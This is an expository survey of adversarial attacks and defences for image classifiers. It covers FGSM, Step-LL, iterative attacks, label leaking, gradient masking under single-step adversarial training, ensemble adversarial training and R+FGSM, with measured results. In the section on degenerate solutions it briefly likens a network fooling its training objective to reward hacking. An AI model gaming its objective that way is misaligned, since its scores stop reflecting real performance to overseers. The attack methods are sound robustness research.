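In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels. A budget of 2 halved the accuracy. Accuracy then hardly changed up to a budget of 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where people could not recognise the images either. If the loss were linear, it would rise sixteen times as much at 32 as at 2. The plateau would be expected if a longer step along the same line often passes the point of highest loss.

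*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets between 2 and 32. The paper also uses Step-LL, which applies the targeted form of FGSM, x − ε·sign(g), with the network's least likely class as the target.

ImageNet contains many similar classes, so FGSM may only make a classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack that targets it makes the classifier mistake a dog for something like an aeroplane.

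Under Step-LL, the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2 and 27.2% at 4 and 8, then rose to 29.5% at 16. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the rise means that Step-LL made worse use of the larger budget. Tramèr and colleagues later compared Step-LL with a multi-step attack on 1,000 images at a budget of 16/256. On an ordinary Inception v3, Step-LL reached an average of 19% of the multi-step attack's loss, and the two attacks' perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.13. Step-LL can still cause many errors, because an image needs only a moderately high loss to be misclassified.

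The iterated attack in the two 2016 papers, called the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM with small steps:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by one brightness level in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for a total of ε + 4 or 1.25ε rounds, whichever is smaller.

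A budget of 8 takes 10 gradients and a budget of 16 takes 20, which lets a pixel reach the edge of the budget with a few steps left for corrections. The least-likely-class version instead moves down the gradient of the loss for that class, and it fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the iterated perturbations looked finer than FGSM's and did not always lie at the edge of the budget. The second pixel in the two-pixel example stops inside the budget for the same reason. But taking many steps does not always help. Yao and colleagues attacked small CIFAR networks at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 and saw no difference between FGSM and a ten-step version.

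### Why the stronger attack transferred less

To test transfer, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images on one network and gave them to three others. The four networks were two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, a third with a smoother activation function in place of ReLU, and Inception v4. None had any adversarial training. At a budget of 16, the results were:

| Attack | Error on the source network | Error on the other networks | Share of successful perturbations that transferred |
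|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 45–55% | 47–59% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 40–51% | 30–46% |
| Iterated least-likely | 99–100% | 27–35% | 9–15% |

The least-likely attack was the most effective on the source network but the least effective on the others. Its transferred perturbations added only about 5 to 13 percentage points to the other networks' error rate of about 22% on unaltered images.

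Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not test this. The geometry of ReLU networks makes the idea plausible, because the first gradient may reflect a broad slope that similar networks share, while each later gradient responds to kinks specific to one network.

Kurakin and colleagues' experiments with photographs support the same conclusion. They printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and counted how many the network then classified correctly. They used 102 images for each attack and budget, and in one series chose only images that the network had confidently misclassified before printing. At a budget of 16, printing and photographing undid 5.1% of the FGSM perturbations, 60.0% of the basic iterative ones and 87.5% of the least-likely ones. The iterated perturbations depended on fine detail that printing and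 photographing destroyed, even though the network stayed the same.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also carried out the first adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with perturbed versions and gave each a weight of 0.3, so the perturbed images made up 23% of the total weight. They drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget. This failure is easier to explain if training only lowers the loss at the one distance where the attack lands than if it removes the damaging perturbations.

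A network trained with FGSM classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on unaltered images, 86.2% on images perturbed with a budget of 2, and 88.7% on images perturbed with a budget of 8.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of added and subtracted brightness depends on that label. Because the transformation is so simple, a network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after the corresponding attack that did not.

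The remedy is to construct the attack without the true label. Training and testing with Step-LL gave 72.0% to 73.4% accuracy on perturbed images, below the 77.3% on unaltered images. The higher accuracy on perturbed images also disappeared under iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. For testing, the paper also recommended FGSM with the network's predicted label in place of the true one. Training with this variant helped little, giving 43.2% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at a budget of 2, compared with 40.7% without adversarial training. Training with random noise did not help, as on MNIST, and two kinds of noise gave 38.3% and 38.8%.

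Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network. The network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3, but the attack caused so many other errors that nobody noticed.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation. In its experiments, accuracy was higher on perturbed images than on unaltered ones even when the attack did not use the true label. In networks trained by Kurakin and colleagues' method, the correlation between gradients at the original and perturbed images turned slightly negative for budgets between 1 and 3. A step along the original gradient could then lower the loss, as it does beyond 0.04 in the worked example.

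Both mechanisms may contribute. The drop in accuracy after the switch to Step-LL is good evidence that the label matters. But even the network trained and tested with Step-LL became slightly more accurate as the budget grew, from 73.5% at 2 to 74.5% at 8. That difference is too large to be sampling error on 50,000 images, and a leaked true label can't easily explain it.

### Resistance to one step but not to many

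Kurakin and colleagues chose Step-LL for their main training runs. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Attack | Training | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
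| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterated least-likely | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated least-likely | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Training removed nearly all the damage from Step-LL and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. It gave almost no protection against the iterated attacks, and the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method.

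With twice as many filters in each layer, the trained network was almost as accurate under single-step attacks as on unaltered images, but no network came close to this under iterated attacks. Replacing ReLU with a function that declines again for large inputs raised accuracy under the iterated least-likely attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at a budget of 2, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at 16. Training on iterated perturbations took a lot of computation and did not produce a robust network. Kurakin et al. suspected that robustness would require much larger models, though multi-step training with random starts (PGD) succeeded on smaller images in 2017.

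Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the trained network had "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks, because the iterated perturbations that could break it rarely transferred between networks. Single-step perturbations transferred well but seemed harmless to it. However, the team had measured transfer only between ordinary networks, and had tested the trained network only against perturbations from its own gradient. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues showed that the conclusion was wrong by attacking the trained network with single-step perturbations from other networks.

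## Single-step training bends the loss near the data (2017)

Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted single-step attacks almost completely but hardly resisted iterated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explained this by showing that training against a single-step attack has two best solutions. The network can have no damaging perturbations near the data, or it can still have them but with a loss that bends so sharply near each image that one gradient does not lead to them.

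### Two ways to a low training loss

Adversarial training should minimise the largest loss within the budget. With FGSM as the attack, it minimises the average of L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) instead, where g comes from the network's current parameters. A sufficiently flexible network can bring this average close to zero under either of two conditions:

- Robust solution: L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.
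- Degenerate solution: L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) ≈ 0, but max L(θ, x + δ, y) is much larger.

Both maxima are taken over all δ within the budget. The second solution exists because the parameters determine both the loss at the perturbed image and, through g, which perturbed image the attack produces.

An example with a single brightness value and a budget of 0.03 shows why the training objective has the same value for both:

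| Move δ | Loss, robust network | Loss, degenerate network |
|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At δ = 0 the slope is 1 in the robust network and 40 in the degenerate one. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves the value up by 0.03 in both networks, and the resulting loss is 0.08 in each. The loss on the original image is also the same. In the degenerate network, a move of −0.03 would reduce the probability of the correct class to 5%, but no term in the objective depends on the loss there.

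More training of the same kind does little to correct this. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is the probability of that class minus 1. This is about −0.08 at a loss of 0.08, compared with −0.95 at a loss of 3.00, so training on the FGSM images barely changes the parameters any more. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the objective provides no way to escape such a solution. They compared the problem to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

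*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this general problem, called gradient masking, as preventing a model from revealing meaningful gradients. Several earlier defences masked gradients through their design. Defensive distillation, for instance, made the gradient numerically unstable. Single-step adversarial training contains no such component, so any masking must come from the training itself. The argument so far shows only that a degenerate solution is available, and measurements are needed to determine whether training reaches it.

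### Measurements on the trained Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with Step-LL, and trained a larger ImageNet classifier, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The average ratio of Step-LL's loss to an iterated attack's loss was 19% for the ordinary Inception v3 but only 7% for the trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8%.

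The 19% and 7% figures make sense only as the single-step loss divided by the multi-step loss. The paper describes Step-LL as getting "within 19%" of the optimum loss, which would normally mean reaching at least 81% of it. On that reading, the fall to 7% after training would mean the attack had improved, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The true maximum loss may be higher than what the iterated attack found, so the true ratios may be even lower.

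The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02, which left them almost orthogonal. They were still somewhat related, since two random sign patterns with more than 150,000 values typically have a cosine of less than 0.003.

The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the trained one, so a flat loss does not explain the low ratio. The loss is flat when a network is so confident that it hardly changes around an image, which leaves slopes close to zero whose signs carry little information. The trained network's loss was steep at the data, as in the degenerate column of the example, but following the slope did not produce an effective attack.

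To see the shape of the loss, Tramèr and colleagues plotted it over a plane through a single image, at the points

x + ε₁·g + ε₂·g⊥.

Here g is the sign pattern of the trained network's own gradient. The second direction, g⊥, is an orthogonal sign pattern from the gradient of Inception v4, chosen because perturbations along it fooled the trained network. The loss curves sharply close to the image, and the gradient there poorly reflects the loss over the rest of the plane.

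In a similar pair of plots for an MNIST network, the loss rises steeply along the network's own gradient within about 0.03 of the digit, but stays between roughly 0.0001 and 0.0003. Over the full budget of 0.3, it hardly changes in that direction, while along the other network's gradient it climbs to around 1 and the prediction becomes wrong. So a bump in the loss far too small to affect any prediction is enough to set the direction of FGSM. The plots show two directions out of hundreds or many thousands, for images on which the transferred attack was known to work, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

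In a further test on 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues found that training had made the gradient useless to an attacker on most images but left a minority highly vulnerable. They built sets of up to 100 mutually orthogonal sign patterns that all lean towards the gradient. If the loss were linear, each pattern in a set of k would raise it by 1/√k as much as FGSM would. In the ordinary Inception v3, more than 50 patterns caused an error on 30% of the images. In the trained network, at budgets of 10 or more brightness levels, no patterns caused an error on about 80% of the images, but around 90 or more did on most of the others.

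### Perturbations from other networks

The transfer check described earlier gives evidence that does not depend on the trained network's gradient at all. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL perturbations at a budget of 16/256 on five networks and measured the resulting errors on 10,000 images:

| Source of the perturbations | Error of ordinary Inception v4 | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of trained Inception v3 |
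|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v4 | 60.2% | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 39.2% | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Trained Inception v3 | 31.1% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 36.6% | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Trained Inception ResNet v2 | 30.9% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The trained Inception v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on unaltered images. Single-step attacks computed from its own gradient raise that by 4.6 percentage points, while those computed from Inception v4's gradient raise it by 14.3. An attacker who knows the model's parameters therefore does worse than one who doesn't, although the first could always use the second's method.

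This contradicted Kurakin and colleagues' claim of indirect robustness against black-box attacks, though adversarial training did help against them. The ordinary and adversarially trained Inception v3 models both have an error rate of 22.0% without an attack, so the errors that attacks add can be compared directly. Training removed about 90% of the errors added by a white-box Step-LL attack, but only about a third of those added by perturbations computed on Inception v4.

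The third row of the table shows that perturbations computed on the network trained against Step-LL were weak against undefended networks. On Inception v4 they caused 31.1% errors, against 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only memorised what Step-LL perturbations look like, the perturbations computed on it should still have damaged other networks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that training had made the attack itself worse, beyond any overfitting to its output.

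Perturbations from the trained Inception ResNet v2 caused the fewest errors in the two ordinary networks, but they caused an error rate of 35.9% in the trained Inception v3, almost as high as perturbations from Inception v4 did. So the gradient of a network trained this way may still point to weaknesses that another such network shares. But perturbations from the trained Inception v3 caused an error rate of only 25.7% in the trained Inception ResNet v2, lower than those from any ordinary network.

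### MNIST and the exception of input dropout

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and used the predicted label in place of the true one to prevent label leaking. The ratio in the table is again the single-step loss as a share of the multi-step loss:

| Network | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, FGSM training | Error of trained network under its own FGSM | Highest error under FGSM from an ordinary network |
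|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional, ReLU | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| B: convolutional, input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| C: convolutional, tanh | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 29.3% |
| D: fully connected | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 32.1% |

The ratio fell in every network, and in all but one, transferred perturbations caused more errors than the network's own. Network C's error rate was 3.7% in the usual white-box test and 29.3% under perturbations from network B. Network D kept the highest ratio, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to the network being very close to linear. A network that cannot bend its loss much is less able to reach the degenerate solution.

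The exception was network B, which has input dropout. During training, this sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero each time the network processes an image. The random mask presumably varies the perturbations used in training, so a bend at one exact point is no longer enough. Removing the dropout layer brought the degenerate behaviour back.

Input dropout slowed training and left network B with a fairly high error rate on its own FGSM examples. It helped networks A, C and D only marginally, and dropout in the intermediate layers did not help at all. Tramèr and colleagues did not try input dropout on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) returned to the idea and attributes gradient masking to overfitting on single-step perturbations. It reports that single-step training with scheduled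 dropout achieves results on par with multi-step training in much less time.

### When training reaches the degenerate solution

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the losses under FGSM and PGD at different stages of FGSM training. Early on, both attacks raise the loss by similar amounts. By the end, the loss under PGD is far higher than under FGSM at a budget of 8/255. In networks trained with PGD, the difference stays small throughout.

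The training budget also matters. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) repeated the measurements on CIFAR-10. The table shows each trained network attacked at its own training budget, and the ordinary network attacked at 8/255. The cosine is between the FGSM perturbation and a ten-step PGD perturbation.

| Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Cosine | Gradient norm |
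|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Step-LL, 8/255 | 31.5% | 23.5% | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Step-LL, 16/255 | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| FGSM, 8/255, successful run | 33.5% | 27.5% | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| FGSM, 8/255, failed run | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 27.0% | 23.0% | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Single-step training at 8/255 could produce real robustness, close to the 29.5% accuracy under PGD that PGD training reached at the same budget. At 16/255 it led to the degenerate solution with both attacks. The two FGSM runs at 8/255 ended at opposite extremes, an instability that researchers by then called catastrophic overfitting. Every accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy in the failed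 networks are far too large for the sample size to matter.

The failed networks also had the steepest gradients, which agrees with the rise from 0.10 to 0.17 in Inception v3. When Gomes followed the gradient away from the images, the average loss of the failed networks rose sharply and then fell rapidly. The loss rose only a little in robust networks, while in ordinary networks it rose quickly and stayed high.

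Successful training makes the two perturbations more alike, but in the trained Inception v3 they became less alike. This change is better evidence of masking than the low cosine of 0.02, which is not a sign of masking by itself because the ordinary network's cosine is low too.

### Taking the perturbations from other networks

Since the degenerate solution depends on the network's influence over its own attack, Tramèr and colleagues proposed removing that influence. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the perturbations from other networks, trained beforehand and then kept fixed:

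1. For each batch, choose a source at random from the current network and the fixed ones.
2. Compute Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the images.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the altered and unaltered images together.

When perturbations come from a fixed network, the network being trained cannot weaken them by bending its own loss. It can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. Training on these perturbations can also take less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training, because the fixed networks' gradients can be computed in advance. But the perturbations were harder and slowed learning, so Inception v3 needed about 280 passes over the data instead of 187.

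To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues computed perturbations on three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4 and two versions of ResNet, another family of image classifiers. They used single-step and multi-step attacks, 20 combinations in all, and reported the highest error rate:

| Network and training | Unaltered | White-box Step-LL | Highest error under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
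| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

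Errors under transfer fell in both architectures, while errors on unaltered images rose by up to about two percentage points. For Inception v3, the ratio of single-step to multi-step loss rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, almost matching the ordinary network's 19%. For Inception ResNet v2, it rose from 8% to 14%. The third fixed network lowered the transfer error by only 0.6 percentage points and raised the white-box error by 13.3. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that a greater variety of perturbations added little.

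On MNIST, adding adversarial examples from three fixed networks to the training data cut network C's highest transfer error from 29.3% to 14.5%. Network B, which had not shown the masking, barely improved.

The method did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks in general. Their error rates were about the same as those of the network trained with Step-LL alone, both under the iterated least-likely attack and under an attack that takes a small random step before computing its one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to defend against black-box attackers, who can use such perturbations only if they transfer to the target model, which they rarely did at the time.

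They supported this aim with a theorem. If one trains on N images with perturbations from fixed networks, then with high probability

|training loss − loss under a future attack| ≤ D + 2R + a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

R measures how flexible the family of networks is and also vanishes as N grows. D, the discrepancy, measures how differently the future attack and the training attacks affect the networks in that family. More data does not reduce D, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee against an attack much stronger than those used in training.

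The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 held up well at first, coming first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its average accuracy was 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Its creators then released it, which exposed it to white-box attacks, but most of the top final entries still built on it. Accuracy varied widely between attacks, though. The winning defence, from another team, fell to 11.8% under some of them. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the released network.

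Researchers later developed stronger transfer attacks. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that an attack by Wu and colleagues had cut the accuracy of the same Inception ResNet v2 to 22% at 16/255. Under the worst of the original transfer attacks, its accuracy was 73% at 16/256. By 2020, other researchers had also made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet, which gave some robustness to white-box attacks as well, and the note describes ensemble adversarial training as superseded.

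## A random step before the gradient (2017)

Single-step training can curve the loss surface near the image. To avoid this region, Tramèr and colleagues proposed moving the image a small distance in a random direction and computing the gradient there. They called the attack R+FGSM, or R+Step-LL when the gradient step targets the least likely class.

### The algorithm

R+FGSM divides the budget ε between a random step of size α, which must be smaller than ε, and a gradient step of size ε − α:

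1. Draw a number from a Gaussian distribution for each pixel value and keep only its sign. Add α to the value if the sign is positive and subtract α if it is negative. This gives x′ = x + α·sign(noise).
2. Compute the input gradient g′ at x′.
3. Move every value by ε − α in the direction of its slope, to x′ + (ε − α)·sign(g′).
4. Clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.

R+Step-LL computes g′ from the loss for the least likely class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

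Only the sign of the Gaussian noise matters, so each value moves up or down by exactly α with equal probability, and x′ is always a corner of the box of size α around the image. The two moves add up to at most ε for each value, which keeps the result within the budget automatically. Like FGSM, the attack needs one gradient, and drawing the noise takes almost no computation. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as a single-step variant of PGD.

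The ImageNet experiments used α = ε/2 with a budget of ε = 16/256. The attack moved each pixel value by 8 brightness levels in a random direction, then by another 8 along the sign of the gradient.

### The cost on a linear loss

If the loss is linear, the gradient at x′ is the same as at x, and the random step only uses up budget. With s₁, …, sₙ as the random signs, the attack gains

α(s₁g₁ + … + sₙgₙ) + (ε − α)(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

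The random step's contribution averages zero, so the expected gain is (ε − α) times the sum of the absolute slopes. At α = ε/2, that is half of FGSM's gain. When there are many pixels, the random step's contribution is usually small compared with the gradient step's. If a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 equal slopes, the ratio at this α is typically 1/55.

At α = ε/2, a value changes by the full ε if its random sign matches the gradient's sign, and doesn't change otherwise. On a linear loss, the attack is therefore FGSM applied to a random half of the values, and its perturbation is about 0.71 times as long as FGSM's in Euclidean norm.

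The logistic classifier from the earlier example, with weights (2, −3, 1) and a score of 1.0, shows how the random step weakens the attack. At ε = 0.2, FGSM lowers the score by 1.2 and changes the label. R+FGSM lowers it by 0.6 on average. Only one of the eight equally likely sign patterns for the random step changes the label, and one other brings the score to exactly zero.

If R+FGSM does better than FGSM, the loss cannot be linear within the budget. The improvement may come from g′ giving a better direction than g, but it may also come from the shorter gradient step alone. In the earlier quadratic example, the full step of 8/255 passed the peak and gained 0.41, while a step of 4/255 gained 0.57. R+FGSM would also gain about 0.57 on average there, without finding a better direction, as long as the random step changed the signs of few slopes and had little effect on the loss itself.

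### Getting past a bend

A loss with a small bend around the input shows how the random step can find a better direction. Suppose the loss depends on a single value, with a slope of −1 within 0.02 of the original and +1 everywhere else:

| Move δ | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.06 |
| −0.05 | −0.01 |
| −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.10 | +0.06 |

With ε = 0.1, the slope at the starting point is −1, so FGSM moves to δ = −0.10 and lowers the loss by 0.06. R+FGSM with α = 0.05 starts from either −0.05 or 0.05. The slope is +1 at both points, so the gradient step of 0.05 ends at 0 or 0.10. The loss changes by 0 or +0.06, an average of +0.03, and the higher value is the true maximum.

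The attack's effect depends on the size of the random step, α. With α = 0.01, the random step stays inside the bend, so the attack follows the same wrong slope as FGSM and lowers the loss by 0.05 on average. With α = 0.09, the random step leaves the bend, but only 0.01 is left for the gradient step, and the loss rises by just 0.01 on average.

Escaping is harder with thousands of pixels, because a random step is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction. In a CIFAR-10 image, a random step of size α typically shifts the image along FGSM's line by only about α/55. If the loss had a long fold across that line, the random step would move along the fold and stay inside it. The random step can escape only if the bend ends within a short distance in most directions. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such a bend.

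### Errors on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues compared three white-box attacks on 10,000 images. The two-step attack is the iterated least-likely method with two gradients:

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained with Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
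| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained with Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step had by far its largest effect on the trained networks. It raised the error the attack added from 4.6 to 42.8 percentage points in the trained Inception v3, and from 1.6 to 17.7 in the trained Inception ResNet v2. With this step, an attacker with the model's parameters did better than one who transferred perturbations from another network. The best transferred attack against the trained Inception v3 reached 36.3%.

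Measurements by Kurakin and colleagues help rule out the shorter step as the main cause. Under plain Step-LL, their trained Inception v3 was slightly more accurate at a budget of 8 brightness levels than at 16. Halving the step along the original gradient therefore caused no extra errors, so the jump to 64.8% must come from computing the gradient at a different point. In the ordinary Inception v3, halving the step added 2.3 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 10.4 for the random step. The comparison is approximate because a half-size step moves every value by half the budget, while R+Step-LL leaves about half of them unchanged.

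Training with Step-LL made both networks less vulnerable to R+Step-LL than their ordinary counterparts. But R+Step-LL is far from the worst case, since the iterated least-likely attack broke the Inception v3 trained this way almost completely.

### Is the gradient worse than a random direction?

Tramèr and colleagues were surprised that R+Step-LL beat the two-step attack on the trained Inception v3, by 64.8% to 58.3%. The two-step attack uses twice as many gradients and starts with a move along the gradient instead of a random move. They concluded that the trained network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

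The difference is too large to be sampling error on 10,000 images. The random start also led in top-5 error, by 37.1% to 29.6%. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring ones.

Results from the other trained network, Inception ResNet v2, do not support the conclusion. The two-step attack caused more errors there, 41.6% against 37.5%, and its top-5 error was also slightly higher. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from only one of two networks, both trained by the same method. The survey by Wiyatno and colleagues repeats the argument with Inception v3 as its only example.

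Even for Inception v3, the gradient is worse than a random direction only for the first step. A random step alone causes few errors, and R+Step-LL still uses the gradient for its second step. The gradient may make a poor first step because training used budgets from 0 to 16 brightness levels. A half-size gradient step therefore produces the kind of image the network was trained on, and the loss may be curved there too, while a random step produces an image unlike those used in training. But the same should be true of Inception ResNet v2, where the gradient was the better first step.

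After ensemble adversarial training, the two-step attack was again the stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues took this as further evidence that the ensemble-trained networks had meaningful gradients.

### Ordinary networks and the MNIST results

The random step also helped against all three ordinary ImageNet networks, by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that a network's loss is generally less smooth near the data, even without adversarial training. All three networks belong to the Inception family, though, and the MNIST results are mixed. At ε = 0.3, the error rates were:

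| Network | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, R+FGSM | FGSM-trained, FGSM | FGSM-trained, R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional, ReLU | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B: convolutional, input dropout | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C: convolutional, tanh | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D: fully connected | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

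The results for the trained networks agree with those on ImageNet. The random step greatly strengthened the attack on four of the five networks. The exception was network B, where input dropout had already prevented most of the masking. The random step did not always undo all of the masking. It raised the error rate of the trained network C to 17.1%, but perturbations transferred from network B caused an error rate of 29.3%.

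Among the ordinary networks, A and D became clearly more vulnerable and B slightly more. C did not change, and B without dropout became slightly less vulnerable. Equal error rates do not show that the loss is linear, because an error rate measures only how many images cross the decision boundary. If half of FGSM's increase in the loss is enough to push most of them across, R+FGSM can match FGSM's error rate with a much smaller increase. But because of the ties, the MNIST results cannot support a general claim about roughness near the data.

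Very confident predictions could also explain some of the gains on MNIST. When the correct class's probability p is near 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score, p − 1, is close to zero. A sign step still works as long as the computer can represent the slope, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. If the correct score leads each of the other nine by 20, 1 − p is about 0.00000002, so the computer rounds p to 1 and the correct class contributes nothing to the gradient. A random step that reduces the lead to 15 would restore that contribution. The attack would then improve even if the loss were smooth near the digit.

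The rounding explanation fits the results for the trained networks less well. In the earlier MNIST plots, even the trained network's tiny loss near the digit corresponds to values of 1 − p more than a thousand times the rounding gap. The explanation also does not fit the ImageNet experiments, which used Step-LL. When the network is confident in another class, the slope of the Step-LL loss with respect to the least likely class's score is close to −1, so it does not vanish. Rounding is therefore a plausible cause only for the ordinary MNIST networks, and it has not been tested there.

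R+FGSM's advantage over FGSM shows that the loss curves somewhere within the budget, but not that it curves more near the data than elsewhere. In the quadratic example, R+FGSM beats FGSM even though the curvature is the same everywhere. Showing that the loss curves more near the data would require comparing its curvature at the images with its curvature at points farther away.

### Weaker transfer to other networks

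R+Step-LL perturbations transferred less well than plain Step-LL perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues tested every pairing of the five ImageNet networks, and the transferred error rate was lower with the random step in all twenty:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Network attacked | Fall in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Ordinary | Trained | 3.7 to 4.9 |
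| Trained | Ordinary | 6.3 to 9.7 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.5 to 1.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the transfer rate as "much lower", which fits some of these pairings better than others. With perturbations from Inception v4, the ordinary Inception v3's error rate fell only from 43.8% to 42.6%. The trained Inception v3's rate fell from 36.3% to 31.4%, a drop of about a third in the errors the attack had added.

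The random step should reduce transfer somewhat. It uses half of the budget without targeting any network, and about half of the values end up unchanged. If two networks share a nearly linear weakness, this perturbation exploits only half of it.

R+Step-LL perturbations computed on the trained Inception v3 caused a 64.8% error rate in that network but only 26.7% in the ordinary Inception v3, which misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered images. Perturbations that exploited a weakness shared by ordinary networks should have raised the ordinary network's error rate more, so the gradient beyond the bend seems to lead mostly to weaknesses specific to the trained network.

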